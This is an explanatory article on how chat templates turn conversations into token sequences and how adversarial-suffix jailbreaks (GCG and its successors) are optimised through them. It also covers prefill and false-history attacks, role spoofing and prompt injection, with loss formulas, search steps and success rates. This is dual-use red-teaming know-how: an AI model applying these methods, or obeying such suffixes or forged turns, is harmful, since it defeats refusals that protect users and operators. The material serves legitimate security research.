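# Chat templates and adversarial suffixes: how the format of a conversation exposes aligned chatbots to attack

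## How a conversation becomes one sequence of tokens

A chat template is the fixed pattern that turns a conversation with a chatbot into the single sequence of symbols a language model reads. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a message to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. A computer search finds the string by trying many small changes and keeping the ones that help, and the result often looks like gibberish. The two are connected because the template puts only a handful of fixed symbols between the suffix and the start of the model's reply.

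### Tokens, prediction and attention

A language model works on tokens, the numbered entries of a fixed vocabulary. Most are words or pieces of words. *Key Concepts*, in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, an English token covers three to four characters. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 entries. Of these, 151,643 come from byte pair encoding, a procedure that looks for pieces that spell out text in as few tokens as possible. The other three are special tokens, which mark the end of a document, the start of a speaker's turn, and the end of a turn. Ordinary text does not normally produce them.

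Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | all tokens so far). The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. Chat models work the same way. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used open-source library for running models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

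Inside the model, each position in the sequence has a state, a long list of numbers that a stack of layers updates one after another. In Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released in August 2026, the list has 5,120 numbers and the stack has 64 layers. Attention is the operation by which the state at one position takes in information from others. At position i the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, and it compares this with a key vector kⱼ from each position j. A close match gives position j a large weight:

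weight of j at i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Z

Here d is the length of the vectors, and Z is the sum of the same expression over positions 1 to i, so the weights add up to one. The layer then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and updates the state at i with the result.

The sum stops at i, so a position takes information only from itself and earlier positions. This is what "causal" means in "causal language model". Adding text to the end of a message therefore leaves the states of the earlier words unchanged. The added words can change the reply only through the states at their own positions and at those that follow. Information can reach the reply in steps, with one layer carrying it from the added words to a template token and a later layer carrying it from there to the reply.

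Newer models use standard attention in only some of their layers. In Qwen3.8-27B, one layer in four uses it, and the other three carry forward a running summary of the earlier tokens. The one-way rule holds in both kinds of layer.

### What the template adds

The template is a small program that takes a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and writes them out as one string with markers in between. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints one that stops with an error unless user and assistant messages alternate after an optional system message. System, user and assistant are the three traditional roles. The system prompt holds standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot, the user's messages hold questions and requests, and the assistant's messages hold the model's replies. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out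 that people who use a chatbot see only the finished conversation and none of this structure.

After the last message, the program adds the tokens that open an assistant turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message, according to Hugging Face. A caller with access to the template can also supply the first words of the reply, known as a prefill, which the model then continues.

The modern form of this markup dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released ChatML (Chat Markup Language) with its API for ChatGPT. *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023) reproduced the syntax on the day of the release, with the turn markers listed as tokens, separate from the strings of ordinary text. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these markers. Other laboratories adopted the format. Qwen uses it, and Liquid AI's *chat template*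 documentation describes the format of its LFM2 models as "ChatML-like". OpenAI has since moved to a format named harmony for its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download.

Even two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The table compares Qwen's format with the one in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

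| | Qwen3 and later | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a turn | A start marker, the role name, a line break | The same order, with a different marker |
| End of a turn | An end marker | A different end marker |
| Role names | system, user, assistant | system, user, model |
| Reasoning before the answer | Between two thinking tags; on by default in Qwen3.8 | In a "thought" channel; a special token in the system turn switches it on |
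| Results from tools (Qwen3 format for Qwen) | Inside a user turn | Inside the model's turn |

Qwen's markers have changed little between generations. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community page on Hugging Face, offers one template file for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. Gemma's have changed more. Google designed the earlier instruction-tuned Gemma models for only two roles, user and model, with no system turn. This matters when reading comparisons between models. For example, in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 a system prompt that asked for safe answers but ran Gemma 2 without one.

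### One conversation, numbered

Suppose a garden centre runs a chatbot with the system prompt "Only discuss gardening." A user types "Write a limerick about cats. Keep it short." If we count each word, full stop, line break and marker as one token, the model receives 27 tokens in the ChatML format, and its reply starts at the 28th.

| Positions | Tokens | Part of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | start marker, "system", line break | Opening template |
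| 4–7 | "Only", "discuss", "gardening", full stop | System prompt |
| 8–12 | end marker, line break, start marker, "user", line break | Opening template |
| 13–18 | "Write", "a", "limerick", "about", "cats", full stop | User's text: the request |
| 19–22 | "Keep", "it", "short", full stop | User's text: the rest |
| 23–27 | end marker, line break, start marker, "assistant", line break | Closing template tokens |
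| 28 | first token of the reply | Reply |

A real tokenizer might split "limerick" into two tokens and shift every later token by one position, but the order would stay the same. The user writes only positions 13 to 22. An attacker who replaced "Keep it short." with an adversarial suffix would write positions 19 to 22, directly before the closing template tokens.

Under the one-way rule, the states at positions 4 to 7 are the same whatever the user types. The states at positions 13 to 18, which contain the request, are the same whether a polite remark or an adversarial suffix follows. Position 27 is the first position from which the model predicts part of the reply. Its state yields the probabilities for position 28 and can depend on the system prompt, the request and whatever came after the request.

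The number of closing template tokens varies. Gemma 4 also has five on a plain turn, with "model" in place of "assistant". Llama 3.1 has five if its blank line counts as one token: an end marker, a marker on either side of the word "assistant", the word itself and the blank line. OpenAI's harmony format has only three, because the prompt ends at the word "assistant" and the model writes the next marker, which indicates whether reasoning or an answer follows.

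When a reasoning model has thinking turned on, it may start by writing its reasoning, and the answer the user sees comes much later. With thinking off, the template may add more tokens of its own. A Qwen3 example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* ends with an empty thinking block after the assistant opener, which puts a few more tokens between the user's text and the reply. Google suggests a similar empty block for the larger Gemma 4 models, which sometimes start reasoning even with thinking off.

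### How training gives the roles their meaning

A system prompt has more authority than a user's message because of training, not because of anything in the attention formula. Developers first train a base model to continue text of all kinds, and at this stage role markers have no particular function. They then train the model further on conversations formatted with the template's markers.

This second stage usually has two parts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make the replies in example conversations more probable. In the numbered layout, that means lowering the sum of −log P(token | all earlier tokens) over the reply, from position 28 onward. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way on ordinary conversations, including only the assistant's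 portions in the sum. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Ackerman and Panickssery also describe how the roles differ in the training data. System prompts never ask for anything bad, and training favours replies that follow them. Training improves the assistant text. User text comes from outside and can contain typing errors, insults and harmful requests. A model trained on many such conversations treats the same sentence differently depending on the marker in front of it.

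The model learns to refuse through the same process. Developers put requests for dangerous help in the user's turn and favour replies that decline. After enough of this training, a dangerous request at positions 13 to 18 makes the first words of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", highly probable from position 28.

The gardening bot refuses to write a limerick about cats because it was trained to obey its system prompt, which tells it to stick to gardening. The limerick is harmless, and an ordinary chatbot would write it without that instruction. A chatbot should refuse to help build a weapon even with no system prompt, and research on adversarial suffixes mostly concerns requests of that kind. The limerick request is a safe but imperfect stand-in for them.

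Developers also train models to rank the roles when instructions conflict. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), a model should follow the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool's output. OpenAI specifies five levels for gpt-oss, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. In gpt-oss, the developer message, one level below the top, contains what most people call the system prompt.

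Models don't always learn this ranking well. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned in a controlled setting to tell system tokens from user tokens often used the type of task and closeness to the beginning of the text as shortcuts. The second shortcut would mean that a system prompt gets some of its authority from coming first. The researchers got a cleaner separation by changing the position IDs, the numbers that encode where each token stands, to mark the boundary between roles. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which the hierarchy proved brittle in commercial models, and attributes such failures to models giving the user's request too much weight internally. So the gardening rule at positions 4 to 7 strongly influences the reply, but other tokens in the sequence can outweigh it.

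### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get past the model's rules. For example, the user who wants the limerick from the gardening bot has to get past its system prompt. In prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, and the user is usually the victim. A user might ask the bot to summarise a web page about roses in which the page's owner has hidden an instruction for chatbots to recommend one brand of fertiliser. The user never asked for that recommendation and may not notice the manipulation. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* calls this indirect prompt injection, which it defines as malicious input from an external source, typically a tool's output, that causes behaviour the user or the designers did not intend.

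The template determines where the planted line ends up. Qwen3's format wraps tool results in tags and puts them inside a user turn. Gemma 4's puts them inside the model's own turn, while harmony gives tools a separate role at the bottom of the hierarchy. The only protection each format offers is a marker that the model has learned to follow, and an attacker may try to forge one.

The terminology is not settled. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses "user prompt injection" for attacks by the user, which are jailbreaks under the distinction above. Adversarial suffixes are also jailbreaks, because the user appends the string and wants the answer.

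## Which tokens a user controls

The user of the gardening bot writes only 10 of the 27 tokens that come before the reply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a method of searching for adversarial suffixes that works within this limit. In the paper's example prompt, which has the labels "System:", "User:" and "Assistant:", the user can control only the text after "User:".

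That statement is part of a threat model, an account of what an attacker can see and change. In the numbered layout, the text after "User:" fills positions 13 to 22, and the attacker cannot write positions 1 to 12 or 23 to 27. The attacker could also change the request at positions 13 to 18, but Zou and colleagues keep it fixed because they wanted one suffix that would work after any request. Their search changes only the suffix. They write I for the set of positions the search may change, so here I = {19, 20, 21, 22}. Even with only four free positions, Qwen's 151,643 ordinary tokens allow about 5 × 10²⁰ possible suffixes.

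*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives its attacker the same control over the text but less information about the model. This attacker works through a chat window and cannot see the weights or training data, change the system prompt or alter earlier messages, but can try many versions of a message and use the replies to choose the next one. Zou and colleagues instead ran their search on open models, where they could compute gradients. They then tried the results on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, where they could write no more than any other user.

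A user can also ask the model to open its reply with particular words. In one attack, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic phrase and then answer the forbidden question. The attack stopped working when they replaced the phrase with "Hello!", so the choice of phrase mattered. Because the request is inside the user's turn, the model still generates the token at position 28, which may begin a refusal. A caller who can supply a prefill writes that token directly.

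### How control widens with access

The table shows who can write each part of the sequence. "Earlier assistant turns" are replies from previous rounds of the conversation, so the one-message example has none.

| Access | System prompt (4–7) | User's text (13–22) | Earlier assistant turns | Closing template tokens (23–27) | Start of the reply (from 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat window | No | Yes | No | No | No |
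| Developer's API | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| API that accepts a prefill | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| Self-hosted weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The garden centre, in the second row, writes the rule about gardening, and its software passes on whatever the customer types. With many APIs, the software resends the whole conversation each round, including earlier text attributed to the assistant, but this doesn't guarantee that the model wrote that text.

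With a prefill, the service writes the closing template tokens at positions 23 to 27 as usual, starts the caller's text at position 28 and omits the end marker, so the model continues that text. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an attack that uses this feature in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*.

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can delete the closing tokens, invent new roles or retrain the model until it no longer refuses, so they hardly need an adversarial suffix. Suffixes found with this access matter because they may also work for someone who can only type into a chat window.

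An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a web page that the bot reads has less control than any row of the table shows. The attacker writes part of a tool's result, and the template and the user's request surround that text.

Companies can also change which tokens a user controls. In the older Text Completions interface from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, callers sent one long string and typed the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" themselves. The system prompt was whatever text came before the first "Human:". In the later Messages interface, callers fill in a system field and a list of messages with roles, and the service adds the markers.

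### Who still accepts a prefill

Developers had ordinary reasons to use prefills. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page from its 2025 documentation, recommended them for skipping introductory remarks, forcing a format such as JSON, and keeping Claude in character during role-play. To get JSON, a developer could supply the opening brace, and the model would continue from it.

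Anthropic ended support for prefilled assistant messages with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the February 5, 2026 entry in its *Claude Platform release notes*. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives the reason, calling prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

The change affected users who weren't attempting an attack. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained on a Google forum, under the title *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, that most requests to the model were failing. The post included an error message that the conversation "must end with a user message". The user could not tell which company had changed its software.

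Newer Claude models kept the restriction. In *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide to models released in September 2026, Anthropic tells developers that a prefill produces an error and that they should put instructions in the system prompt instead. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, writes that Anthropic also suggests structured outputs, a feature that sets the format of a reply. Developers can still get JSON with either method, but they cannot write the first words of an answer to a dangerous request.

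Prefills remain available elsewhere. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found 22 models that supported them through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, the direct predecessor of Opus 4.6, among others. Prefill support can therefore differ between two models from the same company. For open-weight models, it also depends on who runs them, since anyone with the weights can place text after the assistant marker.

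Wang and colleagues tampered with several parts of the assistant's side of the conversation. Sometimes they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer, which would fill about positions 28 to 52 of the layout. Sometimes they wrote part of the model's reasoning. They also invented a complete earlier reply and followed it with a new user question, so the model wrote its next reply from the first token. None of these methods gave them full control over what the model wrote next. When they inserted reasoning that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference on a harmless question, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, the model moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time.

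Invented earlier replies from the model are harder to block than prefills, because developers have good reasons to send a conversation's history. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to a false history in which the model has already cooperated with misuse, though less so than other models.

With the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic also began to restrict some changes to the conversation history. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that each encrypted block of the model's reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. On several models the check covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers all accounts. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. It does little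 against a false history, because a developer can have the reasoning blocks removed and still send the edited conversation.

### Knowing the template and controlling it

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the template with the weights. An attacker can read the template, place a candidate suffix at positions 19 to 22 and calculate exactly what the model will do after position 27. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) worked this way in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*. They took the official templates for small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from Hugging Face's library and used the same system instruction wherever the format allowed one.

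Knowing the template does not let a user of a hosted chatbot change it. The service adds the closing tokens after it receives the message, so the user can't remove them, reorder them or add anything after them. A user can type the characters of a marker into the message, but the effect depends on how the service converts those characters into tokens.

A developer such as the garden centre, by contrast, controls its system prompt through a field in the API but may never see the markers that the service puts around it. An attacker can also try a suffix without knowing the template, although not knowing the exact prompt makes success harder to predict. Zou and colleagues note that the details of the full prompt depend on the chat program, and they optimised their suffixes on other models before sending them to commercial chatbots.

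### From tokens to text and back

A search such as GCG chooses tokens, but an attacker using a chat window has to enter them as text. The service then runs its own tokenizer on that text, and the resulting tokens may differ from the ones the search chose.

Suppose the search puts the token "gar" at position 19 and "den" at position 20. Written out as text, they spell "garden". A tokenizer with a single entry for that word will normally return one token, and every later token moves one position earlier. The suffix may still work, but the model receives a different token sequence from the one the search scored.

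The condition can be written compactly. Let s be the suffix as a list of tokens, r the text of the request, and T the template. Let dec turn tokens into text and enc turn text into tokens. The suffix survives if

enc(T(r + dec(s))) = the full token sequence that the search scored

Decoding a sequence of tokens into text and encoding that text again does not always return the same tokens, because many token sequences can spell the same string and the tokenizer returns only one of them. Some tokens also stand for only part of a character, such as a piece of an emoji, and if the neighbouring tokens don't complete the character, the sequence does not decode to valid text. A search for adversarial suffixes can avoid both problems by converting each candidate to text and back, and discarding those that change. Someone running the model's weights can feed in token numbers directly, so a success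 rate measured that way may be higher than a chat user could achieve.

The suffix has to be checked together with the surrounding text, because it can join with that text at either end. If a request ends in "cats" without a full stop and the suffix begins with "uit", the last word of the request becomes "catsuit", which the tokenizer might split into "cat" and "suit". This is a particular problem for a universal suffix, which has to follow many requests with different endings. Putting a space or a full stop between the request and the suffix usually helps.

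Whether the user's text can merge with the template text that follows it depends on the kind of marker the template uses. In ChatML, the user's text ends directly before a special token. Tokenizers normally pick out special tokens first and process the text between them separately, so the token at position 22 cannot merge with the end marker at position 23. Older formats that use ordinary words as labels give less protection. If the user's message ends with a full stop and the template continues with two line breaks and "Assistant:", a tokenizer may combine the user's full stop and the template's line breaks into one token.

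The same thing can happen at the start of the user's text, even in ChatML, where position 12 is an ordinary line break. If the user's message begins with another line break, the two may merge into a single token, and the user has changed a position that seemed to belong to the template. Some templates prevent this by removing spaces and line breaks from both ends of a message. A suffix ending in a line break would then lose its last character before reaching the model.

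### The last position before the template

Position 22 is the last one the user controls in the example. The system prompt and the whole request come before it. Under the one-way rule, the states at positions 19 to 22 can therefore depend on every word of "Write a limerick about cats." The states of an adversarial prefix, placed before the request, would be the same whatever request followed. But a prefix could change the states of the request's own words, which a suffix cannot.

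This rule limits the attack that Winninger and colleagues designed. Like GCG, the attack changes a chosen part of the prompt and leaves the rest fixed, but it aims for particular internal states rather than a particular opening phrase. They note that the earliest state it targets can't come before the first token it changes. If the suffix starts at position 19, the attack can't affect the states at positions 13 to 18, but it can affect those at the closing template tokens. In one version, they found that targeting the state of the last token in the prompt, which would be position 27 here, was enough.

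Normally, only those closing tokens come after position 22, but developers can sometimes add more. Starting with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lets them place a system message after a user's turn, so the garden centre could repeat its rule between the customer's last word and the reply. Anthropic added this feature so developers could change instructions during long sessions without losing the savings from stored computation.

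In the plain case, the tokens at positions 23 to 27 are the same for every customer, but their states vary with what the customer types.

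## How a suffix is optimised through the template

GCG searches for tokens at positions 19 to 22 that maximise the probability of a chosen reply opening, which starts at position 28. It scores each suffix by running the model on the whole templated sequence, keeping all other tokens fixed.

### The loss

For the gardening bot, the attacker might choose the opening "Sure, here is a limerick about cats". Let x stand for the 27 tokens of the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes this opening:

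L(x) = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

A lower loss means a more probable opening, and a loss of zero would mean certainty. To compute the loss, the program places the opening after position 27 and runs the model once, which gives the probability of each token in the opening without generating any text. *Claudini* (2026), which compares more than 30 attacks of this type, defines the loss the same way, with the system prompt and the chat template as part of x.

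Supervised fine-tuning lowers the same kind of sum by changing the model's weights. GCG leaves the weights alone and changes the text.

An attacker could instead aim for a complete answer, such as one particular limerick. Zou and colleagues rejected this because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and another one may be more probable under the model. A complete answer also fits only one request, so it is a poor target for a universal suffix. Targeting the opening is usually enough, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

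The opening repeats the request because a suffix could easily obtain "Sure" alone by changing the subject. For example, the suffix "Never mind, how do I prune roses?" would make the gardening bot very likely to begin with "Sure", but the user would get advice about roses. Zou and colleagues give a similar example, in which the suffix asks for a joke. Such a suffix gets a high loss if the opening has to mention a limerick about cats.

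With a reasoning model, the attacker must also decide where to put the opening. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a GCG attack that puts it directly after the marker where the model's reasoning begins. The reasoning can run to more than 1,000 tokens before the answer starts, and including them all in the search would be infeasible. The attack therefore works only if compliant reasoning leads to a compliant answer.

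### One step of the search

To keep the arithmetic short, take only the first three tokens of the opening: "Sure", the comma and "here". The suffix starts as four exclamation marks, one at each of positions 19 to 22. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of the opening probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is then

L = −log(0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8) = −log 0.008 = 4.83

Replacing one exclamation mark with another token might lower the loss. Qwen's vocabulary allows about 600,000 such replacements, and GCG uses gradients to guess which ones are worth testing.

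Each token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. The gradient gᵢ describes how the loss would respond to a small change in the embedding at position i. One backward pass, which calculates from the loss back through the model to the input, gives gᵢ for all four suffix positions. The gradient includes both the suffix's direct influence on the reply and its influence through the closing template tokens.

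Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, show how GCG turns the gradient into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If e_old is the embedding of the current token and e_new that of a possible replacement, then

estimated new loss = L + gᵢ · (e_new − e_old)

This estimate is accurate for tiny changes, but replacing a token is a large change, so the estimate can be far off. The loss may even rise when it was estimated to fall. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist the k most promising tokens for each position. It then creates a batch of candidates, each made by replacing the token at one random position in the current suffix with a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on every candidate to get the exact loss and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

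Here is how a step with three candidates might go, with invented numbers:

| Position changed | Estimated loss | Exact probabilities of the three tokens | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (current suffix) | – | 0.02, 0.5, 0.8 | 4.83 |
| 21 | 2.30 | 0.015, 0.5, 0.8 | 5.12 |
| 19 | 3.60 | 0.04, 0.5, 0.8 | 4.14 |
| 20 | 3.90 | 0.10, 0.6, 0.8 | 3.04 |

The replacement at position 21 had the best estimate but made the opening less probable. GCG keeps the replacement at position 20, which lowers the loss to 3.04 and raises the probability of the three-token opening from 0.8% to 4.8%. The bot would still almost always refuse, so the search continues. GCG recalculates the gradients at every step because the best token for position 19 may depend on the one now at position 20.

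This procedure is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient because it changes one coordinate (one position in the suffix) at a time and greedily takes the best change it has tested. It takes that change even if every candidate is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

### How much work the shortlist saves

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, and the Llama-based models they attacked have a vocabulary of 32,000. Testing every replacement of a single token would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 runs of the model in each step. GCG instead shortlisted 256 tokens for each position, giving 5,120 possible replacements, and tested 512 candidates per step. Over all 500 steps it tested 256,000 candidates, fewer than a single exhaustive step would require.

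Even so, testing candidates is by far the largest cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimated the number of arithmetic operations in one step. If the model has N parameters, the text has M tokens and the search tests B candidates, the search part of a step takes roughly

(B + 3) × 2NM operations

The 3 stands for the gradient, counted as three ordinary runs of the model. With 128 candidates tested per step, the gradient made up about 2% of the search's computation. The formula leaves out a further reduction in computation. Because of the one-way rule, a program can compute the states at positions 1 to 18 once and reuse them for every candidate.

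The computation GCG needs rises quickly with the size of the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for up to ten steps against three sizes of Qwen2.5, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Reaching a 50% attack success rate took 20 trillion operations on average for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 trillion for the one with 7 billion. Ready-made tricks such as role-play or encoding the request needed only 23 trillion on the larger model. An attacker who only wants an answer from one such model may therefore have little reason to use GCG. A full run of 500 steps would take far more computation.

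### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for several requests. If s is the suffix and Lⱼ the loss for request j, the search tries to minimise

L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + Lₘ(s)

Each request has its own target opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about cats" or "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". The requests also differ in length, so the same suffix may start at position 19 in one prompt and position 24 in another. GCG limits the size of each prompt's gradient so that no single request dominates, then adds the gradients to make one shortlist and picks the candidate with the lowest total loss.

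Zou and colleagues got better results by introducing their 25 requests gradually. The search starts with one request and adds the next only once the current suffix works on all the earlier requests.

The same method can optimise a suffix against several models at once by adding their losses and gradients. This is straightforward if the models share a tokenizer, because their gradients then have entries for the same tokens. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. In another run they added two sizes of a similar model, Guanaco. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, and some of these suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots.

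A suffix can work on several requests even if the search used only one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each from a single request. Most of them worked on at least 2% of the requests in a larger set, which is a low bar, and their strength varied widely.

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that summing the losses can lead the search to keep lowering the loss on a request that already works while neglecting one that the model still refuses. This happens because the loss for an easy request stays above zero even after the model has begun to comply. They therefore also score suffixes on the half of the requests with the highest losses.

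### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues first tested GCG in a white-box setting, where the search can use the weights and gradients of the model under attack. They compared it with three earlier methods. AutoPrompt, from 2020, also uses gradients to shortlist candidates and then computes their exact loss, but at each step it chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there. GBDA and PEZ rely more on the gradient. GBDA adjusts probabilities over tokens, while PEZ adjusts continuous vectors and maps them to the nearest tokens.

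All four methods optimised 20 tokens over 500 steps, and AutoPrompt and GCG also tested the same number of candidates per step. The test material came from AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests that the researchers made for this purpose. In the string test, the model had to produce an exact text, and the optimised tokens made up the user's whole message. In the request tests, any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. The table shows the success rates in percent.

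| Model | Method | Exact string | One request per suffix | One suffix, the 25 requests used in the search | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
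| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

AutoPrompt was almost as good as GCG at getting Vicuna to comply with requests. The difference was much larger on Llama 2 and in the string test, although the two algorithms are nearly the same. In the toy example, AutoPrompt could have missed the useful replacement at position 20 if it had chosen position 21 for that step.

On Llama 2, a single shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes optimised separately for each request surprisingly worked on only 56%. This may be because the shared search moves on to each additional request with a suffix that already works on others, whereas a separate search starts from scratch.

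### Better targets and starting points

Later work supports the idea that the starting point matters. I-GCG, a 2025 refinement of GCG, first finds a suffix for an easy request, then starts the search for every other request from that suffix. When Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2, I-GCG succeeded on 100% of requests and plain GCG on 54%. Without the easy request's suffix as a starting point, I-GCG's success rate fell to 68%, even though they allowed up to 1,000 steps per request instead of 500.

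In the toy example, the first token of the opening accounts for 3.91 of the initial loss of 4.83. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* that this token was also the main difficulty in real searches. GCG gives every token of the opening the same weight, so it can select suffix changes that help the easier tokens instead of the first one. Liu and colleagues first searched for a suffix that makes a general first word such as "Sure" probable, then used that suffix to start a search for the full opening.

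This doubled the success rate on HarmBench's test requests for Llama 2, from 19.5% to 39.0%, with the same total of 500 steps. The suffixes from the first stage were not good enough at getting replies that dealt with the request, which fits Zou and colleagues' reason for repeating the request in the opening.

Even a full opening doesn't guarantee an answer. A model may write "Sure, here is a limerick about cats" and then add that it can only discuss gardening. It may also keep to the letter of the opening and continue with something harmless. TAO-Attack, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes the loss to deal with both cases. It first collects some of the model's refusals and penalises suffixes that make a refusal probable after the opening:

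L = −log P(opening | x) + α log P(refusal | x, opening)

The strength of the penalty, α, was set to 0.2. Once the model reliably writes the opening, the method instead penalises whatever unhelpful continuation the model is currently producing.

TAO-Attack also changes how the shortlist is chosen. GCG's estimate can rank a token highly because its embedding is far from the current one, even if the change points in a poor direction. TAO-Attack first selects the tokens whose direction best matches the one in which the loss falls fastest, then considers the size of the change. In a test that started from a version of GCG with 55% success, the new shortlist raised the rate to 65%. Using the penalty on refusals in place of a more elaborate opening then raised it to 100%, so most of the improvement came from changing the search's objective.

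### Faster and broader searches

Xiao and colleagues argue that one long search is a poor use of computing time, because the suffix with the lowest loss at one step may not lead to the best final suffix. They replaced a run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising runs for 50 steps each. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and the search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes.

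It's unclear why the search took less than half the time, since the total number of steps was the same. The paper's template also puts the optimised string before the request and tells the model how to begin its reply, so the result may not carry over to a plain suffix. One table in the paper's appendix still has a note that its standard deviations are placeholders.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced the backward pass with a simple linear model, trained to predict the gradient from the states that the attacked model produces in an ordinary run. The prediction affects only which candidates the search tests, and the search still uses the exact loss to choose which one to keep. The attack handled about 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second as ordinary GCG, with similar success rates.

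That speed-up is hard to reconcile with Ehghaghi and colleagues' estimate that removing the gradient would save only about 2% of the search's computation. The speed-up is possible if the search tests far fewer candidates per step, or if the backward pass is much slower in practice than expected from its operation count. The predictor also needs training for each model and type of request, so the method is worthwhile only for someone who runs attacks for many requests.

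Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes. On HarmBench, these worked on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama 2, compared with 49.4% and 17.2% for GCG. Some requests therefore get through with almost any string attached, and GCG's success rate is hard to interpret without subtracting those requests.

### How much stronger the newer methods are

New methods usually look better than GCG in the papers that introduce them, but those papers often run GCG with its original settings. *Claudini* compares the algorithms on five models with equal computing budgets. Each attack had to make the model produce ten random tokens, a task with nothing specific to refusals. The table gives the average loss (lower is better).

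| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 |
| GCG, original settings | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned settings | 3.26 |
| TAO-Attack's shortlist, original settings | 3.26 |
| Best algorithm written by an AI agent | 1.85 |

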